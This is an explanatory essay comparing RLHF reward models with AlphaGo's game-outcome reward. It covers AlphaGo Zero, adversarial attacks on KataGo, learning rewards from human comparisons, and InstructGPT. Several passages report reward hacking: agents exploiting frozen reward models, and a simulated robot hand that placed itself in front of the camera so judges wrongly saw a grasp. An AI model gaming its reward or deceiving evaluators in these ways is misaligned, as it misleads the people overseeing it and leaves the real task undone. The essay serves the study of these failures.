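# Why RLHF falls short of AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning: reward models as proxies for human judgement

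## Background: how AlphaGo learned from winning, 2016–2017

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second network, called the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, also learned by reinforcement learning, but its score was based on whether it won the game.

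AlphaGo learned from winning, while chat models learn from a prediction of what people like. In an August 2024 post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known version of the question of what chat models lose as a result. Any answer has to start with how AlphaGo worked and where its kind of learning failed.

### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score called the reward, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The network that chooses the actions is called the policy. It gives a probability p(a | s) to each available action a in each situation, or state, s. In Go, the state is the board and the actions are the legal moves. An episode is one complete run of the task, which in Go is a game from the empty board to the final count. AlphaGo's reward is zero after every move until the game ends, when it is +1 for a win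 or −1 for a loss. This final number, usually written z, is a true reward because the rule that defines success in Go also determines it.

A value function gives the outcome that a player can expect from a position. It is the average result from state s if both sides go on choosing their moves by the policy p:

v(s) = E[ z | s, both players follow p ]

A value near +1 means an almost certain win, near −1 an almost certain loss, and 0 an even game. The value depends on who is playing, since a position that strong players win easily may be even between beginners. A value network estimates this value.

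The policy gradient is the rule that turns outcomes into changes in the policy. After a game the program goes back over its moves and, at each one, shifts the network's weights ρ in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

The derivative points in the direction that makes the chosen move more probable. Multiplying it by z makes every move from a won game more probable and every move from a lost game less probable. This rule is crude because it reinforces a blunder in a won game as much as the move that won the game. It still works because blunders are more common in lost games than in won ones, so the wrong adjustments cancel out over many thousands of games.

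A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the episode is a complete answer. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it is a policy before any reinforcement learning begins. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it to predict the tokens of a smaller set of good answers, many of them written by people. Both steps are imitation, and reinforcement learning starts from the policy they produce.

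To say how far training has moved a policy from that start, researchers use the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a trained policy p and a starting policy p₀ it is

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two policies agree. If a model used to split its answers evenly between two phrasings and now picks one of them 90 per cent of the time, it has moved by about 0.37. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, to hold the policy near the place where it started. AlphaGo's update has no such term, and the rest of this history suggests why it could do without one.

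A proxy reward is a score that stands in for what the designers actually want. The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In Go, for example, the beginner who captures more stones tends to win, so captures are a fair proxy for winning at that level. But a program rewarded for capturing stones would pursue captures at the expense of territory, and more training would only make it better at capturing stones.

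### AlphaGo in four steps

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reduced the search by using a policy network to select the few moves worth considering and a value network to evaluate positions without playing the game to the end.

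DeepMind first trained a 13-layer network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the KGS Go Server, an online Go site. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. DeepMind also trained a much smaller network that was right only 24.2 per cent of the time but took 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds. Both networks were trained to match the human's move whether it was good or bad, just as a language model is trained to match example answers.

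In the reinforcement learning stage, a copy of the imitating network played against earlier versions of itself. The program drew these opponents at random from a growing pool so that the network would not learn to beat only its latest version. Each game ended with a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and the program used the policy gradient to update the network. After 10,000 batches of 128 games, the new network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the imitating one. It also won 85 per cent against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11 per cent against Pachi. AlphaGo's self-play training took one day on 50 graphics processors, compared with around three weeks on the same number for its imitation training.

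The team trained the value network third, at first on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate new positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the program play more than 30 million new games and took one position from each. In every game, the imitating policy played up to a random point, the program made one move completely at random, and the stronger self-play policy finished the game. The position after the random move, paired with the game's result, became the training example. With this data, the error was 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, which indicated that the network was memorising much less.

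The last step joined the networks in a tree search, which runs while AlphaGo is playing. Each simulation walks down the tree of possible moves, at every point taking the move with the highest sum

Q + bonus, with the bonus proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions searched so far beneath that move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favors moves with a high P early in the search and shrinks as N grows. AlphaGo evaluates each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a game played out to the end by the small fast network. After all the simulations, it plays the move it has visited most.

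Half of that average is a learned estimate, and the other half is a real result under the rules, though from fast and rather poor play. AlphaGo's Elo rating was 2,177 with the value network alone, 2,416 with played-out games alone, and 2,890 with both. A 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about three games in four. In October 2015 the program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. A later version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

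AlphaGo's self-play policy easily beat the policy trained to imitate human moves, but the imitation policy was better at guiding the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Training on a true reward made the policy stronger, but it also seems to have narrowed the range of moves it favored.

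### AlphaGo Zero

The 2016 program first learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used none. It started with random weights and was given only the rules. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. For a position s, it outputs move probabilities p and a value v.

The training is a loop. The program plays against itself, and before every move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by its current network. The search produces its own move probabilities, written **π**, which are usually much better than the network's first guesses because they rest on looking ahead. When the game ends, the rules give the winner z. The network then trains on every position to match both, by reducing the loss

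l = (z − v)² − **π** · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too large. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search provides a better target for the next round of training. Before a new network could generate games, it had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best network.

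AlphaGo Zero's policy learns to imitate the program's own search, rather than learning directly from the game's outcome, z, as it would with a policy gradient. The outcome affects the policy through the value estimates that guide the search. Over three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time controls of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version used 48. Researchers have since tried to build similar search and self-play for language models.

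Games from different stages of training show AlphaGo Zero picking up and then dropping the proxy from the earlier example, capturing stones. After three hours it captured greedily, much like a human beginner. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once, and one of these games ended in a half-point win. Capturing had helped when it was a weak player, but the reward counted only wins, so the habit lasted only as long as it won games.

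### The better imitator lost

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compared the self-taught network with one of the same architecture trained on human games from KGS. The human-trained network was better at predicting moves in professional games, getting 54.3 per cent right against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network. But when each network was combined with the search and the two programs played each other, the self-taught program was ahead within its first 24 hours of training.

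It is less clear whether the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win. According to the paper's main text it was, but the paper's table of errors gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177. To stop this network from memorising results, the team gave the outcome term in its training loss a hundredth of the normal weight. Part of its weakness as a player may therefore come from its evaluations, but the experiment cannot show how much.

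The result does show that predicting experts' moves and beating experts are different targets. In the 2016 work, small gains in predicting human moves brought large gains in playing strength. Accuracy is a good guide to strength among networks that all learn by imitation, but it stopped being one once a network had trained for something else, which closely fits the pattern Goodhart's law describes. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the digital card game Legends of Code and Magic, also found that closer imitation did not translate directly into stronger play, though there too the value network may be part of the explanation.

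A program that starts by imitating humans can far surpass them if something other than human judgement scores it afterwards. AlphaGo Master started from human games, continued with the same self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and beat leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training, but Master also used handcrafted input features, so the margin doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games. Language models also start by imitating humans, so the question for them is what scores their output after that stage.

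### What made the reward good

The rules of Go determine who won, so no one has to be asked, and two honest counts of the same final board agree. But human scoring conventions are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are precise enough for a computer to apply to any board, although matches still used Chinese rules. Even a true reward has to be written as a program, and someone has to choose which program to use.

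The count also takes almost no time. At one minute per game, a person would have needed more than nine years without a break to judge AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. The larger run used 29 million games.

The count also works on any position the policy reaches, which is less obvious but probably more important for what follows. Unfamiliar positions are the ones that matter for a program meant to surpass human players. In its first hours AlphaGo Zero made nonsensical moves that no human would play, and near the end of training it played corner sequences that no human had thought of. The rules determined the winner equally reliably in both cases. A network trained on human games to judge who was winning would have been least reliable on these positions, because it would have seen nothing like them.

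In Go, winning is the goal itself, not a proxy for something else. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that self-play moves the policy towards "the correct goal of winning games", away from predictive accuracy. A program that wins more by exploiting the scoring rule is therefore playing better Go.

The reward still carries little information, since a game of 150 moves yields one bit at the end. David Wu, who built the open-source Go program KataGo, explains in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the part of the network that predicts the winner therefore learns slowly and with a lot of noise, while the part that picks moves gets feedback throughout the game. To compensate, Wu trained on more games and used fewer positions from each for learning moves. A reward model can score any answer immediately and on a fine scale, so it might well have the advantage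 if the amount of feedback were what counted.

### The value network is a learned score too

One objection to this contrast is that AlphaGo's search also used estimates from a value network to choose moves, and those estimates were sometimes wrong. Why should the value network be any safer than a reward model?

Part of the answer lies in how the 2016 training used it. In its second pass the team subtracted the value network's estimate from the outcome, so that the policy gradient multiplied each step by z − v(s) instead of z. If the program was heavily favoured, with v = 0.8, a win now gave a push of only 0.2 and a loss a push of −1.8. The surprises did most of the teaching. An error in v does no lasting harm here, for a reason that takes one line to show. Averaged over the moves the policy might make, the subtracted part is v(s) times

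Σ p(a | s) · ∂ log p(a | s)/∂ρ = Σ ∂p(a | s)/∂ρ = ∂(1)/∂ρ = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. A bad estimate makes the updates noisier but leaves their average direction alone. An error in a reward model has no such protection. It stands where z stands, so it changes the direction in which the policy moves.

In AlphaGo Zero the value network has more influence, since the search is guided by it and the policy is trained to match the search, so an error in the value network can mislead the policy for a time. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search will favour moves that lead there, and the program will reach such positions in many games and lose more of them than the network predicted. Each loss enters the training data with z = −1, and training the network to reduce (z − v)² lowers its estimate, v. Because the network trains on positions from the latest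 500,000 games, the errors that most affect the policy's play receive the most correction.

AlphaGo Zero's training let an estimate replace a game's actual result only when the program resigned, which it did to save time when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. To check these estimates, DeepMind turned resignation off in 10 per cent of games and played them to the end. It then set the threshold so that fewer than 5 per cent of resignations would be in games the program could have won.

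A reward model in the usual form of RLHF gets no such treatment. Developers fit it to a set of human comparisons and then hold it fixed while the policy trains. If the policy finds a kind of answer that the model overrates, it receives a high reward, writes more of the same, and receives more high rewards. No game ends and no result arrives to contradict the score. Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train the reward model again, which restores some of the correction, but at the price and pace of human labour, and only as far as people can see what is wrong. Both networks are learned and both are fallible; outcomes keep correcting one of them and not the other. (The 2016 value network sat somewhere between, since the team fitted it once, to games by a finished policy. For the match against Lee Sedol they repeated the cycle several times.)

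### Where a true reward did not help

Correction by outcomes works only on positions that come up in the games, a limit that took some years to discover. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for positions that self-play had missed. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an adversary solely to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the weights, and on the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

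The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones in territory that any human would call KataGo's, and KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and let the game end. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, the territory with the stray stones did not count. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of the time after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's compute. The researchers easily patched this flaw by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

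They then trained another adversary against the patched version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. Trained with about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

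The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by reaching positions where KataGo's value estimate is badly wrong. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which amounts to a string of free moves at the start. *Humans strike back* (2026), in The Korea Times, reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour. Shin said afterwards that there was no certainty of doing it consistently. KataGo had changed in the years between, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they give an idea of how far worst-case strength can fall below ordinary strength in one line of programs.

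The rules correctly scored every game with these ring positions as a loss for KataGo, so the reward was not at fault. But KataGo had trained against itself, and because it rarely builds or attacks such rings, it had rarely suffered the losses that would have taught it to handle them. Wu attributes the weakness to a shortcut the network uses to judge whether a group of stones is safe, which works for ordinary groups but fails when a group loops back on itself.

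If missing games cause the weakness, adding them to the training should fix it. KataGo's developers tried this from December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for the attack, reports that a network from May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary without any search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved network, its win rate recovered to 47 per cent, using a slightly different ring of stones, even with the network searching 4,096 positions per move.

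Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had been training the network on a growing share of such positions for over a year. A newly trained adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in a network from late 2023, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

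Next they ran a nine-round arms race in which the defender trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against the defender. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker. But a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, won 81 per cent of games against it when the defender searched 512 positions per move. More search helped the defender, and at 4,096 positions the same adversary won only 4 per cent. The last attacker from the arms race, which took more compute to train, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions.

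Their third defence was to use a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misread large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it by self-play to the level of top professionals. It lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted version of the ring attack. The researchers suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because playing an identical opponent encourages little exploration, but they could not rule out a weakness of deep learning in general.

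Any fixed attack was easy to defend against, but no defence held against an attacker that kept learning. The 2026 card-game study suggests the same: agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained specifically to exploit them, though there was only one such run for each defence. In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the ring positions correctly because it has seen many more of them, but that the research problem is "still unsolved". A person usually grasps the idea after a few examples, whereas the network needs to see the variations one by one, and there are too many combinations of ring size, eye shape and open points to supply them all.

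## Learning a reward from human comparisons in video games, 2017–2018

For most tasks, nobody has written a rule like the one that decides a game of Go. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Anyone can see whether the robot has succeeded, but a reward function would have to compute success from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one.

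Hand-written substitute rewards tend to fail the way rewarding captured stones would fail in Go. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a highway simulation that rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow until the cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no one can merge and slow them down.

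Imitation, AlphaGo's first step, requires someone who can demonstrate the task, which is hard when the task is moving a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Having people score everything the policy does is also impractical, because reinforcement learning often takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore asked people for a small number of judgements, trained a network to predict them, and used that network to score the rest of the policy's behaviour.

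OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height and a few other quantities. The robot trained on that reward also flipped, but less elegantly.

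### Acting, comparing and refitting

The method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy plays the game and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these cope fairly well with a reward that changes during training.

In the second process, a person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds per comparison. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They were told to consider only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into the situation. The policy therefore had to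 learn how to bring about the events that the judges preferred.

The third process refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far and sends the new version back to the first process. In the Atari experiments, the program kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that recent behaviour carried enough weight. Labelling continued throughout training but slowed to about a tenth of its initial rate after 45 million frames.

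The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people compared clips much more consistently. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked less well than picking pairs at random.

### From choices to scores

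A comparison shows which clip someone preferred, but the policy needs a number. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Strengths must be positive, while a network's output can be any number, so the usual step is to write pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) and let the network produce r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) then gives

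P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))]

The last expression is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. Elo ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Here the items are clips, and a clip's score r is the sum of the rewards the model gives to each step in the clip.

If two clips have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will split evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better clip a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. With a large enough gap the prediction approaches certainty, which is unrealistic, because a person sometimes presses the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers will favour either clip, so the prediction becomes

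P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

This lowers the prediction from 88 to 84 per cent at a gap of 2 and caps it at 95 per cent, however large the gap.

Training then adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is the cross-entropy

loss = −[ μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P(2 beats 1) ]

where (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. Suppose the first clip leads by 2. Leaving the random answers aside, the loss is 0.13 if the person agrees and 2.13 if not. The push on the gap is equal to the probability that the model had given to the other answer, so it is 0.12 after an expected choice and 0.88 after a surprising one.

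The allowance for random answers matters most when someone picks the wrong clip by mistake. If the reward model scores the chosen clip 10 lower than the other, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and a gradient close to its maximum. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and the gradient is almost zero, so one mistake does little to distort a score that many other comparisons support. The loss without the allowance later became the standard way to train reward models for text, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

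### What comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the difference between clips' scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. A reward model's score of −1 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other clips, whereas a reward of −1 in Go always means a lost game. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to have an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread.

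The team compared clips of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step also cancels out in the comparisons. If every run lasts equally long, the constant doesn't change which policy is best. But if the policy can end a run early, a positive constant rewards it for continuing and a negative one rewards it for stopping. The team had removed early endings for a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent a hint that falling is bad.

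In principle, comparisons can reveal the size of the gap in reward between two clips. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, given enough comparisons, the estimate converges to the real reward up to an additive constant. The result depends on people making errors in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy choices can carry more information than perfect ones. Under this formula, the gap is 1 if the better clip wins 73 per cent of the time and 2 if it wins 88 per cent of the time. A judge who never makes a mistake picks the better clip every time in both cases, and so reveals only the order.

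A comparison label records which clip is better but not by how much. This was a limitation in the Atari work, where many of the labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. In the follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out that 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it sees clips with scores in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, it failed to learn how many more points the game gives for bringing rescued divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

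### Testing the learned reward against a hidden score

Atari games and simulated robots were good test cases for learned rewards because they already have true ones. The researchers hid the true rewards from the agent, even blacking out the on-screen score in Atari games, and used them afterwards to measure how well the agent had done. They could also compute "synthetic" labels from the hidden rewards and compare them with human labels.

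On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running or balancing a pole, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although progress was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually led to high reward later. In most of these tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. However, the true rewards were simple functions of positions and speeds, and each result with human labels came from a single run.

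Results on the seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels, were mixed. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels never did, though they improved substantially. Human labels generally worked as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's own account of the work, also lists Breakout as a failure. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

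Ibarz and colleagues then added an imitation stage. Their agents first copied games by an expert player, then trained against a reward model. The original AlphaGo followed the same order, but its reward was the result of the game. With up to 6,800 comparisons, covering less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience, the agents reached superhuman scores in Pong and the racing game Enduro. The same algorithm trained on the true score still did better in seven of the nine games. In Seaquest it scored 12,400, against 500 with the learned reward, partly because removing the end-of-game signal had left the reward-model agent with little reason to come up for air. In Private Eye, an exploration game, the learned reward led to a higher score, 52,000 against 42,500.

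### When human judgement improved the reward, and when it made it worse

In two of the 2017 tasks, human judges supplied guidance that the true reward lacked. A beginner at Enduro almost never overtakes another car by accident, so the true score gives a learning agent very little feedback. The judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained with the same algorithm on the true score. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the contractors were instructed to prioritise standing upright. Their labels worked much better than synthetic ones, even though the true reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright.

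Reward shaping means rewarding steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself, and it can easily go wrong. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with few rewards, Ibarz and colleagues found that the human judge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. The agent learned to be passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then sometimes gain more reward by missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

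AlphaGo Zero gave up its greedy captures, but these agents had no reason to give up their habit, because the judge's preference for hits was now the reward. Simple mistakes mattered less than this preference. Judges mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs, which did little harm in most games but contributed to the poor results in Montezuma's Revenge.

### What happened when the labelling stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting reward model sometimes taught the agent to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the ball in play in extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The labels in this experiment came from the true score, so human error cannot explain the failure. The early agent had not produced enough of the right behaviour to compare. As the policy improves, it reaches situations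 that the labels do not cover, and Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model can overestimate the reward of these situations and so draw the policy towards them.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a problem of distribution shift. A reward model learns from answers or clips drawn from one distribution, but training the policy against it produces a different distribution. The reward model may be inaccurate on the new distribution even if it was accurate on the original one, no matter how many comparisons it learned from.

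In a stricter test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was good from the beginning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

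Timing seems to be part of the cause. The reward models tracked the true score better over 1,000 steps than over the 25 steps of a single clip. If a model gives its reward slightly too early, for example, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching an objective and backing away, without ever scoring a point.

Agents found such loopholes during ordinary training too. Sometimes the game score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. But once an exploit became common in play, it appeared in the clips, the judge marked it down, and the next version of the reward model no longer favoured it. Reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. This correction worked even though people labelled new clips only about every six hours, during which the agent took over a million steps. On these narrow tasks, a learned reward could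 come close to a true one as long as someone kept labelling the policy's new behaviour. The results of finished games corrected AlphaGo Zero's value network in the same way, without human labelling.

The frozen test, however, both stopped the labelling and started a new agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of starting a new agent more closely, using a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons constant but let the original agent train for longer between rounds of labelling. The original agent got better, while new agents trained on its frozen reward model got worse. Most of the clips from the longer runs showed good running, so the reward model had probably learned little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

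A second experiment, in a small grid of two rooms, showed how this happens. The original agent stayed in the inner room, where the reward was, and the reward network gave wrongly high scores to parts of the outer room that were rare in its training data. New agents sometimes went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the problem in this grid, though McKinney and colleagues do not claim it would at a larger scale. A reward model can therefore be good enough to guide the agent trained alongside it, yet still describe the task incorrectly.

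Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran the 2017 method, with simulated judges, on four tasks that other researchers had chosen because their hand-written rewards are prone to hacking. Performance often fluctuated or declined as more comparisons came in, since a small change in the reward could cause a large change in the policy. Without the true reward, developers would not know when to stop. The team's own method starts from a hand-written reward and uses comparisons to correct it where it scores behavior too highly. The corrected rewards could reliably train new policies even after being frozen. With longer training, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually deteriorated in one where the policy gives insulin to diabetic patients. Work with language models has measured this kind of decline more systematically.

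Continued labelling also works only if people can recognise the problem. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges approved, and more labels from the same camera angle would have rewarded the trick again. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges see how far away the hand was.

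## Reward models for language and the noise in human judgements, 2019–2022

In the Atari experiments, researchers could check a learned reward against the game's hidden score to see whether it had gone wrong. Summaries and advice have no such score, so when OpenAI and then Anthropic applied the method to language, they could check a reward model only against more human judgements, and people often disagree about which answer is better.

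Training with human feedback was also easier in one way for language models, because a pretrained model already writes fluent text and feedback only has to steer it. An Atari agent usually starts with random moves.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that simple kinds of steering need little feedback. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, to continue passages from books. Contractors at the labelling company Scale AI saw four continuations and picked the most cheerful or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. Labellers preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original model's text 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. A model trained instead with a classifier of positive Amazon reviews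 as its reward lost to the model trained on human choices in 77 per cent of comparisons.

Summaries are harder to judge. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took labellers thousands of hours. Labellers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model about ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. As with AlphaGo, training on a score made the policy better than the human examples it had started from.

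The best-known version of the pipeline is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it from GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them a screening test. The work then had three steps.

In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

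In the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt. These comparisons aren't independent, and when the team shuffled them into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together. For the reward model, they used a copy of a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 and replaced its last layer, which normally gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that outputs a single number.

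In the third step, the policy wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward model's score comes once, after the last token, as the result of a Go game comes after the last move.

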